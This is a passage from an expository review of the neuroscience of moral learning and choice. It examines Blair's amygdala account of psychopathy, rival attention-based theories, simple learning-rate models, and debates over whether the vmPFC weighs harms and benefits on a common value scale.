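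Some evidence supports a separate system for social conventions. The ventrolateral frontal cortex responds to angry faces and becomes more active when people get angry or think about conventional transgressions. Patients with damage to orbital and ventrolateral frontal cortex have trouble recognising facial expressions and judging socially inappropriate behaviour. By contrast, according to Blair's 2007 review, people with psychopathy seem to notice breaches of convention and social blunders normally, although they do poorly when they have to separate moral from conventional transgressions. The theory implies that the system should respond more strongly when someone breaks a convention on purpose, but Blair and colleagues report that the region was equally active for intentional and accidental breaches.

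Disgust may have its own pathway. The insula, a region folded inside the side of the brain, responds to disgusted faces and helps animals learn to avoid foods. Blair (2013) distinguishes victim-based, disgust-based and conventional norms, and argues that each develops from its own emotional learning system. A model based on this account would need separate channels for distress, disgust and anger, much as PVLV has separate channels for food and shock.

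### Psychopathy as a test

Psychopathy is a disorder that combines antisocial behaviour with emotional dysfunction, including reduced guilt and empathy. Researchers usually measure it with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which scores 20 characteristics, each on a three-point scale. Psychopathy provides the main test of Blair's theory, because people who respond weakly to distress should also learn less from causing it.

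Much of the behavioural evidence that Blair reviews points in this direction:

- People with psychopathy show weaker bodily responses to others' distress, and they are worse at recognising sad and fearful faces. The recognition problem is clearest in children with psychopathic tendencies.
- They are slow to learn that a neutral stimulus predicts something unpleasant. When they wait for an electric shock during a countdown, their skin responses are smaller than those of other offenders and begin much closer to the shock.
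- They distinguish less between moral and conventional transgressions. Healthy children separate the two most clearly when asked to imagine that no rule exists, but this is where adults with psychopathy and children with psychopathic tendencies are least likely to do so.
- Adults with psychopathy have trouble understanding which situations would make someone feel guilty, although they understand happiness, sadness and even embarrassment.

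Blair's reviews report the direction of these differences but not their size, so they can't show how much of the moral deficit a weak response to distress explains. They do give reasons to doubt that poor reasoning is the underlying problem. People with psychopathy show no general reasoning deficit, and children with autism pass the moral-conventional task despite marked difficulty with planning and control.

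A 1997 study of parenting by Wootton and colleagues comes closer to testing learning. It found that parenting which encourages empathy was linked to less antisocial behaviour in healthy children but not in children with the emotional features of psychopathy. The theory predicts this result if telling a child "look how sad she is" works only when the child finds sadness unpleasant.

Blair thinks early abuse or neglect is unlikely to explain such a child's weak response, because early abuse tends to make the amygdala more responsive to threat. He also cites a study of about 3,500 pairs of seven-year-old twins, in which genetic differences accounted for 67% of the variation in callous and unemotional traits. That figure describes differences within the population studied, and we can't infer from it which genes matter or whether they act through the amygdala.

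Researchers also disagree about what people with psychopathy fail to learn. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* (Lenzen, Donges and colleagues, 2021) explains that some studies suggest a gap in moral knowledge. But people with psychopathy may instead know right from wrong perfectly well and not act on it. If so, a weak response to distress may mostly affect motivation, and Blair's use of the moral-conventional task becomes less secure.

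Even a large experiment can fail to find a difference in moral judgement between people with high and low psychopathy scores. In *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*, Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2015) scanned 88 male prisoners as they watched short scenes of people harming or helping each other. In some runs the prisoners had to say whether an act was wrong, and those with high psychopathy scores were as accurate as those with low scores. However, this task was easier than Blair's, in which participants had to say what would be wrong if there were no rules. A prisoner who had only memorised that hurting people is against the rules could have answered Yoder's questions correctly.

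### What brain scans add

Scans of healthy people provide only limited support for the theory. Blair cites an experiment in which the amygdala and vmPFC were more active when participants saw violence between people than when they saw damage to property. But both regions were also more active for pictures of skydiving than for pictures of someone playing the guitar, so part of the response must reflect how exciting a picture is rather than whether it shows a victim.

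Early scans of people with psychopathy showed weaker activity in the amygdala and vmPFC when they processed emotional words or learned to predict something unpleasant. Blair acknowledges that these scans can't show whether the vmPFC itself is abnormal or is just receiving less input from the amygdala. *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents*, a review about young people with conduct problems, also reports weaker amygdala responses in children to others' distress.

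Behavioural tests suggest the frontal problem may grow with age. In one card game, the chance of winning falls by ten percentage points every ten cards, and both children and adults with psychopathic tendencies keep playing for too long. In another task, an object that always brought a reward suddenly never does. Adults with psychopathy are slow to notice this obvious change, but the children aren't. Blair suggests that a lack of signals from the amygdala may gradually disrupt OFC development, though he also considers separate genetic causes and the effects of drug use. If he is right about development, studying adults with psychopathy can't cleanly separate the amygdala's role from the OFC's.

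Yoder and colleagues compared 28 prisoners who scored at least 30 on the checklist with 32 who scored below 20, and also looked for trends across all 88. When the men judged whether an act was wrong, those with higher scores showed a weaker amygdala response to harm relative to help. When they only had to say whether the scene was indoors, psychopathy was associated with weaker coupling among a set of regions that included the amygdala and vmPFC. Weaker coupling fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the amygdala had failed to send a prediction. The main comparisons also used a lenient statistical threshold with no correction for the number of brain locations tested, so some of the differences may be false positives.

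Lenzen and colleagues combined 45 experiments (single comparisons within studies) on morality, empathy and theory of mind. In 23 of them, psychopathy went with lower activity, and these results converged on the right amygdala, the midbrain, the right inferior parietal cortex and parts of the lateral and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. In the other 22, it went with higher activity, mainly converging on the insula. The amygdala result supports Blair. Neither set of results converged on the vmPFC, which lies well below the dorsomedial area found in the first set.

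The absence of the vmPFC from the findings counts against the theory, but not decisively. Lenzen and colleagues excluded studies that had examined only selected regions, and they call their findings preliminary because the sample was small and some of the experiments weren't independent of each other. They also note that the differences could be consequences of psychopathy rather than causes.

Another difficulty is that different parts of the amygdala may behave differently. *A model of differential amygdala activation in psychopathy (2012)* rejects the idea of a single amygdala function and proposes that the basolateral part is underactive in people with psychopathy. If so, scans that average over the whole amygdala could give mixed results even when the underlying problem is consistent. Yoder and colleagues review some studies in which people with psychopathy had weaker amygdala responses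 to distress and others in which they had stronger ones.

### The attention theory

Joseph Newman and colleagues have a rival explanation, the response modulation hypothesis. *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* (Oba, Katahira and Ohira, 2019) describes it as the idea that people with psychopathy overlook warnings when they are focused on a goal. A mugger with psychopathy may learn little from the fear on a victim's face because he is attending to the wallet. In Morén's network, this inattention would lower S, the strength of the warning stimulus, while R, the unpleasantness of the outcome, could be normal.

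Some of the evidence comes from passive avoidance tasks, in which a person learns to respond to some stimuli and hold back from others. Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, gave 60 male prisoners such a task with money at stake. The prisoners with psychopathy were worse at holding back from stimuli that led to a loss. Metapsychology's *The Psychopath*, a review of a book by Blair and colleagues, reports that the deficit disappears when the task contains punishments but no rewards. Newman's theory would predict this, since no reward remains to distract the person, but the review attributes it to a form of learning that doesn't need the amygdala.

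Stronger evidence comes from experiments that direct participants' attention. A threat normally makes people startle more at a sudden noise, and this increase is usually smaller in people with psychopathy. Yoder and colleagues cite work in which the differences between people with and without psychopathy, in both startle and amygdala activity, shrank when participants had to focus on the threat. If the amygdala simply couldn't respond to threats in people with psychopathy, focusing on the threat would not restore its response this easily.

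In Yoder's own experiment, the difference in amygdala activity appeared when the task was to judge harm. If psychopathy only made people overlook harm, the difference should have been smallest then. Blair's theory can also explain some of the findings on attention, because an amygdala that responds weakly to an emotional stimulus will send weak signals back to the cortex and draw little attention to the stimulus. A low response to distress could therefore be a cause of poor attention, a result of it, or both. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by measuring the response to a victim's distress with and without a competing reward, and checking where the participants are looking.

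### Simulating and measuring the deficit

Blair's chapter describes a simple network for aversive conditioning, adapted from work by Armony and colleagues. One group of units represents the amygdala and another the sensory cortex. Units within a group inhibit each other, and Hebbian learning strengthens connections between the groups. Blair identifies three faults that could stop this network from learning. The amygdala might receive too weak a signal about the unpleasant event, its neurons might fire too little in response to a normal signal, or its connections might strengthen slowly even when the neurons fire normally. He thought researchers were unlikely to distinguish these faults soon, and that their effects would be similar anyway.

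Blair, Mitchell and colleagues (2004), in *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy*, tested how well 19 people with psychopathy and 21 comparison participants learned which numbers earned points and which lost them, in amounts of 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000. The participants with psychopathy responded to more of the losing numbers. The size of a reward affected both groups, but the size of a punishment affected only the comparison group. Oba and colleagues report that a Hebbian model with impaired links between stimuli and punishment reproduced the performance of the people with psychopathy. Such an impairment is therefore enough to produce their errors. But the 2004 study didn't compare fitted parameters between the groups, so it can't identify which of the three faults was responsible.

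Oba and colleagues tried to measure the learning process directly. They screened 411 Japanese students and, for the first experiment, selected 21 who scored high on primary psychopathy (the callous and manipulative side of the trait) and 22 who scored low. On each of 240 trials, the students saw one of four patterns and chose whether to press a key. The right choice had an 80% chance of earning them ¥10 for two of the patterns, and of saving them from losing ¥10 for the other two. The wrong choice had a 20% chance of the same result.

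The researchers then fitted a version of the delta rule to the choices:

V ← V + ε(ρr − V)

As before, ε is the learning rate and r is the outcome. The new number, ρ, is how strongly an outcome affects the person. The best model had a single ρ and four learning rates, for gains, missed gains, losses and avoided losses.

The two groups made similar numbers of errors, but the high-scoring students had a lower learning rate after an avoided loss (0.33 compared with 0.49). For example, if a student expects an outcome of −0.5 and loses nothing, the prediction error is +0.5, so the expectation rises to about −0.34 at the lower rate and −0.25 at the higher one. The groups didn't differ reliably in ρ, and their learning rates after actual losses were nearly the same (0.16 and 0.15).

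This result is a problem for Blair's theory, even though Oba and colleagues consider it the closest match. If psychopathy weakens the link between an act and its bad outcome, we would most expect it to affect how people learn from losses, but the students differed in how they learned from avoiding a loss. Oba and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate also has drawbacks, because avoiding a loss by luck makes a bad option look better than it is, and this may explain why the groups performed equally well.

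A second experiment, with 55 students from across the range of scores, found no overall relationship between primary psychopathy and learning from avoided losses. A negative relationship appeared only among students who scored low on secondary psychopathy, the impulsive side of the trait. Among anxious students, higher primary psychopathy went with faster learning from losses. Oba and colleagues tested 21 interactions between traits (three pairs of traits for each of seven parameters), and three were significant. About one would be expected by chance, so these results need replication.

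The task also used money rather than another person's distress. The kind of punishment can matter, since Newman and Kosson cite earlier work in which psychopaths differed from others in avoiding electric shocks but not in avoiding the loss of money. Someone could dislike losing ¥10 as much as anyone else and still be unmoved by a stranger's crying. The participants were students, and Oba and colleagues measured their traits with a questionnaire rather than Hare's checklist.

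### Weak sensitivity or slow learning

The equation can at least show why Blair's three faults need not have the same effect. Let r be 1 each time an act makes a victim cry, and let V be how unpleasant the learner expects the act to be. Weak input and unresponsive neurons both resemble a low ρ, while connections that are slow to strengthen resemble a low ε. If V starts at zero, then after n trials

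V = ρ(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)

| Learner | After 3 trials | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (ε = 0.2, ρ = 1) | 0.49 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Weak sensitivity (ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.3) | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Slow learning (ε = 0.05, ρ = 1) | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

After three trials, the learner with weak sensitivity and the slow learner are almost identical, so a short experiment can't distinguish them. After a hundred trials, the slow learner has caught up with the typical one, but the learner with weak sensitivity will never get past 0.3. If a stolen toy is worth 0.5 to each of them, only the slow learner will eventually stop stealing.

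Children have far more than a hundred quarrels while growing up, so slow learning is a poor explanation for a deficit that lasts into adulthood, unless the learning is very slow or the lessons fade between quarrels. Weak sensitivity is a better explanation. It also fits the reduced bodily responses to distress, because a slow learner should still react normally to the first cry. And it may explain why punishment size had so little effect in the 2004 experiment, since a ρ of 0.3 for punishments shrinks the difference between losing 700 and 2,000 points from 1,300 to 390. Blair similarly argued in *The emergence of psychopathy* (2006) that genetic anomalies make punishment less salient. Slow learning could still be an additional problem.

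To tell the two apart, researchers would need to use distress as the outcome and continue until learning levels off. They would also need to measure the response to distress before any learning. Choices alone are not enough, because a low ρ in a fitted model can mean either that a person cares little about the outcome or that they choose erratically. It would help to have the same people learn from money too, since an erratic chooser should have a low ρ for both outcomes, while someone insensitive to distress should have a low ρ only for distress.

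The answer would matter for treatment, because a slow learner needs more practice at connecting harmful acts with the victim's distress, but practice won't do much for someone who is only weakly sensitive to that distress. In 2007, Blair speculated that drugs that increase noradrenaline activity might strengthen the amygdala's response in people with psychopathy, and that therapists could then teach them to associate hurting others with the victim's distress.

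## How the ventromedial prefrontal cortex puts different values on one scale

A boy wants a toy but has learned that grabbing it makes his sister cry, which he dislikes. To decide whether to grab it, his brain has to weigh the toy against the crying. According to the common-currency hypothesis, it converts everything good or bad about each option into amounts on a single scale, adds them up and chooses the option with the highest total. Modellers of moral choice usually attribute this process to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC).

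The hypothesis that the brain puts different values on one scale comes from economics. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) cite a 2012 article by Levy and Glimcher as one statement of it in neuroscience, but argue that the brain doesn't normally choose this way.

### Weighing a stranger's loss

In the simplest version of the hypothesis, the value of an option is

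V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Each a is the amount of some attribute, such as money or pain, and each w is a weight that converts that amount into the common unit. Good attributes have positive weights and bad ones have negative weights. Choosing between one piece of chocolate and two doesn't require the conversion, but *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making* points out that choosing between chocolate and salad requires people to weigh taste against health.

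Cushman (2015), in *From moral concern to moral constraint*, imagines a woman who notices $20 lying by the shoes of a stranger at the front of a checkout line. She can point it out or wait and pocket it. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the stranger dropped the money, and that losing it would cause him 5 points of distress on a ten-point scale. The expected distress is 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. If her weights are 0.05 for each dollar and −0.3 for each point of distress, then

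V(keep) = 0.05 × 20 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2

If returning the money has a value of zero, she returns it. Without the harm term, keeping it is worth +1.0 and she pockets it. Smaller changes can also reverse the choice:

| Case | Money | Harm | V(keep) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | +1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 | Return |
| No harm term | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | Keep |
| Only a 50% chance that the stranger dropped it | +1.0 | −0.75 | +0.25 | Keep |
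| Half the weight on distress | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | Keep |

These choices are probabilistic. Under the formula for choice probabilities given earlier, with a β of 5, she keeps the money 27% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second.

The weights also set an exchange rate. One point of distress counts as much as $6, so the expected distress offsets $24. If the stranger's distress stayed the same, she would return a $20 bill and keep a $50 one.

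The harm term can be zero for two reasons. The woman might not expect the stranger to be upset, so *a* is zero, or she might expect it and not care, so *w* is zero. Only the product of *w* and *a* enters the total, so an amygdala that fails to predict distress and a vmPFC that gives the prediction no weight would lead to the same theft. Researchers would have to measure the prediction separately to tell the two apart.

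### How a network picks the winner

A network still has to turn two totals into one act. It can do this with two groups of neurons, one for each option, that excite themselves and inhibit each other, as in the decision network that Rolls discusses. A small version with no randomness is enough to show how it works. Let K be the activity of the "keep" group and R the activity of the "return" group. At each step, both change at once:

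K ← I_K + 0.8K − 0.6R

R ← I_R + 0.8R − 0.6K

Activity can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. Neurons can't fire at negative rates, so each input, I_K or I_R, is 0.3 + 0.5V, where V is the value of the corresponding option. In the woman's case, I_K is 0.2 and I_R is 0.3. Both groups start with zero activity.

| Step | Keep | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
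| 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.00 |

The "return" group starts only 0.1 ahead, but it excites itself and inhibits the "keep" group, so its lead grows until the "keep" group stops firing. Without the harm term, the inputs are 0.8 for "keep" and 0.3 for "return", and the "keep" group reaches its maximum by the second step.

The network takes longer to choose when the options are close in value. Hayden and Niv note that people do too, even when the choice is too trivial to be worth the time. If the network had random firing, as Rolls's does, it would sometimes choose the lower-valued option when the values were close.

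If the brain has a network like this, its activity should reflect each option's value early in a decision and the winning option later. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reviews experiments in which monkeys chose between juices. Some cells in the OFC tracked the value of one juice on offer, others tracked which juice the monkey chose, and a third group tracked the value of the chosen juice. These cells could be the inputs and outputs of such a network. But two groups of neurons can compete in this way over any kind of evidence, so the competition doesn't show that the inputs are totals on a common scale.

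### Evidence for a shared scale

Human brain scans provide much of the support for the hypothesis. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, singles out two regions, the vmPFC and the ventral striatum, that become more active as the expected value of a good rises. They respond to many kinds of goods, including food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes, and their activity predicts how people trade one good for another. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) describes an experiment in which activity in the back of the vmPFC and OFC followed the rate at which participants exchanged money for the chance to see attractive faces.

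However, a region can respond to many goods without measuring their value. Better rewards are also more salient, meaning that they attract more attention and cause more excitement. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) points out that the strongest earlier evidence for a common currency came from studies that used only rewards, in which salience and value rise together. Punishments can separate the two, because a severe punishment is highly salient but has a very low value. The distinction matters for moral choice because a vmPFC signal that rises both for a large gain and for a terrible injury can't be the V in the equation.

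Messimeris and colleagues also separate three kinds of value signal: how good a reward is when it arrives, how good a person expects it to be, and how much it counts in a choice. Only the third is the V that the woman in the queue needs. A scan taken while somebody enjoys a prize can't show how the brain weighs a prize against a stranger's loss.

### Moral dilemmas in the scanner

In a 2010 experiment, Amitai Shenhav and Joshua Greene tested whether moral judgements use the same mechanism by studying choices that varied in the number of possible deaths and their probability. *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* reports that vmPFC activity represented the number of possible deaths multiplied by their probability. For example, a 40% chance that five people die amounts to two expected deaths.

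The article objects that this product is the same for everyone, so it can't explain why two people faced with the same risk choose differently. In the equation, the product corresponds to a, with no w to weight it. The finding shows that the region combines two pieces of information about an outcome, but not that it represents the outcome's value to the person choosing.

Shenhav and Greene (2014), in *Integrative Moral Judgment*, came closer to the full equation. They analysed data from 35 people who read 48 dilemmas in a scanner. In each dilemma, participants could save more lives only by actively harming someone, as when pushing one person off a footbridge stops a runaway trolley that would kill five. After reading each dilemma, they answered one of three questions: which option would produce better results, which they would feel worse about doing, or which was more morally acceptable.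 They didn't know in advance which question they would get, so they couldn't read the dilemma differently to prepare for it.

Shenhav and Greene recoded the answers onto a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where higher numbers mean that the harmful, life-saving option produced better results, felt worse or was more acceptable. Participants mostly agreed that it produced better results (average 0.91). They disagreed much more about how it felt and whether it was acceptable, and both averages were close to zero.

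The researchers then predicted each person's judgement of acceptability from other people's average ratings of the same dilemma. A one-point rise in the rating for results went with a 0.60-point rise in acceptability, and a one-point rise in the rating for feeling worse went with a 0.30-point fall. These two figures correspond to the weights in the equation. The ratings for results varied less, so the larger weight doesn't mean that results mattered twice as much. Across the 48 dilemmas, acceptability correlated about as strongly with feelings (−0.60) as with results (0.52).

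The brain data fit the proposed division of labour fairly well:

- The vmPFC was more active when people judged acceptability than when they judged only results or only feelings. Slower thinking doesn't explain this, since judgements of acceptability took 4.5 seconds on average, between 4.1 for results and 5.1 for feelings.
- Activity in the left amygdala rose with how bad the harmful option felt, and activity in the right amygdala rose as people found the option less acceptable. The same effects on the opposite sides were too weak to be significant.
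- The amygdala and vmPFC rose and fell together most closely when people judged feelings, less closely when they judged acceptability, and least closely when they judged results.

This is good evidence that the vmPFC does more than produce an emotional reaction, because otherwise it should have been at least as active when people thought only about their feelings. But a region that is more active during one kind of judgement doesn't necessarily contain the total on which the judgement depends. Shenhav and Greene acknowledge that they couldn't model the combining step directly, because they collected only one answer to each dilemma. The closest they came was a regression that used activity in both regions to predict acceptability from trial to trial. Acceptability was higher with more vmPFC activity and lower with more amygdala activity, but both effects were only just significant. The coupling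 also doesn't settle Rolls's doubts about the path from the amygdala to the cortex.

In *Emotional and Utilitarian Appraisals of Moral Dilemmas Are Encoded in Separate Areas*, Hutcherson, Montaser-Kouhsari and colleagues (2015) measured each person's emotional and utilitarian appraisals before asking for a moral judgement, so they didn't have to infer both from a single answer. According to a summary by the medical journal NEJM, 28 participants rated bad deeds, such as torturing a terrorist, and good outcomes, such as saving people, on an emotional scale from appealing to appalling and a utilitarian scale from beneficial to costly. The researchers then combined the deeds and outcomes into difficult dilemmas and asked how appropriate each combination was.

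Emotional appraisals correlated with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, the insula and the superior temporal gyrus. Utilitarian appraisals correlated with activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, which people also use to think about other minds. The overall judgement correlated with activity in the front part of the vmPFC. The results fit a model in which the brain works out the two appraisals separately and at the same time, then passes both to the vmPFC.

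Both experiments support the idea that the vmPFC combines feelings with consequences, but their results differ on where the feelings come from. Shenhav and Greene linked them to the amygdala, which Hutcherson and colleagues don't list among the regions in their summary. Shenhav and Greene tested the amygdala specifically, which may have contributed to this difference. Of the two experiments, only Shenhav and Greene's supports a model in which the amygdala supplies the harm term.

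Hutcherson and colleagues found little support for the fight that popular accounts of moral judgement often describe, in which emotion and reason each try to suppress the other. Their finding is compatible with the network of competing groups, because those groups represent options, not kinds of appraisal. The woman's greed and her concern for the stranger can both contribute to the value of keeping the money, and inhibition begins only when that value competes with the value of returning it. *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* notes that the Hutcherson experiment doesn't show whether people reach different moral decisions because they give the attributes different weights.

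The judgements of patients with vmPFC damage are hard to explain if the region integrates values. These patients approve of harming one person to save several more often than healthy people do, but damage to an integrator should make judgements inconsistent rather than bias them in one direction. Shenhav and Greene suggest that the amygdala's negative signal can reach a judgement only through the vmPFC, while explicit reasoning about lives saved can bypass it. Damage would then remove the harm term and leave the rest, as in the second row of the table about the woman in the queue. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the fact and it still needs a direct test. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, responded to the experiment by proposing that the region regulates emotion.

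### Does the brain calculate values at all?

Hayden and Niv accept that activity in the OFC and vmPFC correlates with value, but they doubt that the activity is itself value, meaning an amount on a single scale that covers every kind of good and doesn't depend on what other options are available.

People may choose as if they had added up values without doing so, just as a good billiards player, in the economist Milton Friedman's example, makes shots as if she had worked out the geometry. They might instead use the priority heuristic, in which a person compares two options on the most important attribute, chooses if the difference is large enough, and otherwise moves on to the next attribute, without ever computing a total. In experiments where people choose which information to uncover, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute at a time, which fits this procedure better than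 valuing each option in turn.

People's choices don't always fit a scale of values either. Someone can consistently prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no assignment of numbers can represent that pattern. Hayden and Niv also dispute the textbook argument for subjective value, which is based on the St Petersburg game. In this game, somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $1 and doubles with each toss. The average prize is infinite, yet people won't pay even $10 to play. Daniel Bernoulli explained this in 1738 by proposing that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. But Hayden and Niv argue that the value of each extra dollar would have to fall so fast to explain the game that the same assumption fails to predict other choices.

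Hayden and Niv also object to the recordings as evidence for a common scale. In the experiment that first reported value cells in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), cells responded weakly to a reward B when the alternative was a better reward A, but strongly to B when the alternative was a worse reward C. On a common scale, B should have the same value both times. Some later studies found more stable responses, though Hayden and Niv say that most did not. They think these cells register a preference between the available options. If so, the cells reflect a comparison that has already happened and can't supply the values being compared.

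Neurons might also represent what a reward is, rather than what it is worth. In 2016 Rich and Wallis offered monkeys 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml of juice, and could tell from activity in the OFC which amount was on offer. But this would also be possible if the brain just had a separate label for each amount. Hayden and Niv propose testing whether two offers of 0.05 ml that an animal has never seen together produce the same activity as a single offer of 0.10 ml, as they should if the brain adds values. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had tried this. The test would be especially useful because it checks directly for the addition in V = Σwa.

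A moral version would be easy to design. An experimenter could teach people that one act earns them money and another hurts a stranger, then offer them a new act that does both. The vmPFC's response to the new act should equal the sum of its responses to the first two, all measured from the same baseline.

### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv propose that the brain often learns what to do directly. They use a well-known algorithm with two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic learns how good each situation is on average. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an act that turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. If four acts bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 to choose them. It then always chooses one of the best acts, but no one could tell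 from these tendencies that the second act was better than the first, or that the fourth was as good as the third.

They support the proposal with an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, whose participants learned about one pair of options that sometimes won money and another pair that sometimes lost it. Participants later chose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair. They tended to choose the one from the losing pair, which they had got used to choosing, although the one from the winning pair was clearly worth more. An actor would make this mistake, but so would a learner that stored how good each option was compared with the average of its pair. The experiment therefore counts more strongly against absolute values than against values of any kind.

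For moral learning, the difference matters most when circumstances change. Suppose the boy's sister tells him that she is tired of the toy and won't mind if he takes it. If he learned from her tears to predict her reaction and add it to a total, he can remove the harm term and take the toy at once. If her tears only made him less likely to grab, he will hold back until new experience changes the habit.

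Sripada replies that even an actor depends on a common currency. The signal that strengthens or weakens its tendencies has to combine food, safety, pain and everything else that matters into one number, or the actor couldn't learn which acts are best overall. He therefore distinguishes between a currency the brain uses while choosing and one it uses only while learning.

The reply successfully defends common currencies in general, but it is inconsistent with part of what the moral models assume. In Blair's theory, the vmPFC represents the expected harm while the person is deciding. If the brain uses the common currency only during learning, vmPFC activity during a dilemma needs another explanation.

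Sripada makes a similar argument about shortcuts such as the priority heuristic. He concedes that people who use a shortcut don't choose directly by value, but argues that they learn from experience which shortcut is worth using. They look at a few attributes when those are enough to find the best option, and at more when they aren't. He applies the same idea to conflicts between brain systems. One system may calculate that option A is worth 12 and B is worth 4, while another selects B without assigning values. These outputs have no common scale, but the brain could still compare how useful it is to follow each system, given how accurate and fast the system is and how much effort it takes. People seem to rely more on careful planning when accuracy earns larger rewards, but only in tasks where planning improves accuracy. Sripada admits that the evidence for this higher-level valuation isn't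 decisive.

Sripada also explains why choices can depend on irrelevant alternatives. Suppose employers like two candidates equally, one for her personality and one for her work ethic. When a third candidate arrives who closely resembles the first, the first loses about half her support and the second loses almost none. A fixed value for each candidate can't explain this. In the model he favours, attention moves at random from one attribute to another, and the evidence for each candidate builds up over time. The two similar candidates do well at the same moments, so they split the choices that the first would otherwise have won.

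An attribute's weight then depends on how long a person attends to it. The woman's original weights might reflect equal attention to the money and the stranger. If she instead gives 60% of her attention to the money and 40% to the stranger, and each term changes in proportion, the total becomes 1.2 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 1.2 = +0.24, and she keeps the bill. Newman's theory of psychopathy, in which people focused on a goal overlook warnings, would then describe a change in the weights rather than a failure to learn.

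### A map of the situation

Another group of critics, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), point out in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* that animals don't need the OFC for simple choices between options whose value they have experienced directly. That would be strange if the region's main purpose were to supply values. They instead favour the view that the OFC represents how a task or environment is structured, including what is likely to follow from what. An animal needs such a map to predict outcomes it hasn't met before.

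The map could still matter for morality, because most harmful acts that a person considers are new in some detail. Somebody who has never taken money from a queue, for example, needs to work out who would suffer. On this view, the region would help to supply the expected harm, a in the equation, and other parts of the brain would do the weighing. This view is harder to reconcile with Shenhav and Greene's results. The vmPFC was more active for judging acceptability than for predicting which option produces better results, yet prediction should need a map just as much. But Zhou and colleagues are discussing the OFC, so the two groups may be describing different tissue.

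Experiments that interfere with the brain could decide between these views better than correlations can, but their results so far conflict. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) cites experiments with electrical stimulation as proof that values in the OFC influence choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) also gives the region a role in comparing options. But the title of *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) states the opposite result for the medial part, which Messimeris and colleagues count as vmPFC. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that lesions and inactivation of the OFC have had inconsistent effects, and that value signals also exist in the medial prefrontal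 cortex, the striatum and the thalamus, where interference changes choices too. Perhaps several regions compare values together, so that losing one needn't stop the comparison.

Some parts of the hypothesis now have much better support than others. Shenhav and Greene showed from ratings alone that people's moral judgements behave roughly like weighted sums. The vmPFC is involved when people combine considerations. But nobody has shown that it represents a total value for each option that doesn't depend on the alternatives, so including such a total in a model of the vmPFC is an assumption.

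### Why some acts feel forbidden

Even if the brain does add up values, Cushman thinks the sum leaves out something important about morality. The woman in the queue may feel that she simply has to return the $20, but she never feels that she simply has to keep it. Values exist to be traded against each other, so a sum can explain why murder always seems very bad, but not why it seems forbidden whatever the alternative.

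Part of the feeling could come from model-free learning, which attaches value to an act itself. Cushman's example is an American traveller who leaves a 20% tip in a country where nobody tips. The traveller probably isn't concerned about foreign waiters' income, but tipping has come to seem right even without the usual reasons. A negative value attached to pushing people could likewise persist when someone knows that a push would save five lives. A moral value learned this way is hard to change, but it is finite, so a large enough benefit should outweigh it.

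Cushman suggests three possible explanations. The simplest is that moral weights are so large that they feel absolute. But suppose a man wouldn't kill a stranger for a billion dollars. If his scale is linear, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a stranger counts at least as much as losing $1,000. He should then refuse to drive across town to save $20 if the trip carries that risk. People take such risks all the time, so an enormous weight on death can't be the whole explanation.

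A scale with an upper limit would work better. Neurons can fire only so fast, so the value of money may have a maximum. If that maximum is 1 and killing somebody counts as −5, no bribe is large enough, even though the value of killing is finite. Someone with this scale might still agree to kill one person to save many, if their deaths also count heavily. This would fit how people see the footbridge dilemma as a real conflict but would be outraged by a cash offer for the same push. However, it requires a scale that doesn't stretch when larger rewards become available, and the recordings that Hayden and Niv review suggest that OFC neurons often adjust to the available options.

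Cushman's second suggestion is that the absoluteness lies in the content of a rule, such as "murder is wrong", which has the form of a law. Sripada describes a shortcut, elimination by aspects, that shows how a brain could apply such a rule. A person picks the feature that matters most, discards every option that lacks it, and then considers the next feature. If the most important feature is that an act isn't theft, the woman discards "keep the money" before she considers how much money there is. She could have learned this shortcut because it saves effort and usually turns out well. A common currency might therefore explain why she has the rule, even though she doesn't use that currency when she applies it.

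The third possibility is that the feeling comes from how we judge other people. Because we apply moral rules to everyone, we may come to judge ourselves by them too. Cushman notes that evidence from psychopathy counts against this, since people with psychopathy can judge others much as anyone does and still behave badly. In its favor, he cites studies in which the anterior insula, which responds when people receive unfair offers themselves, was also involved when they paid to correct unfairness between others.

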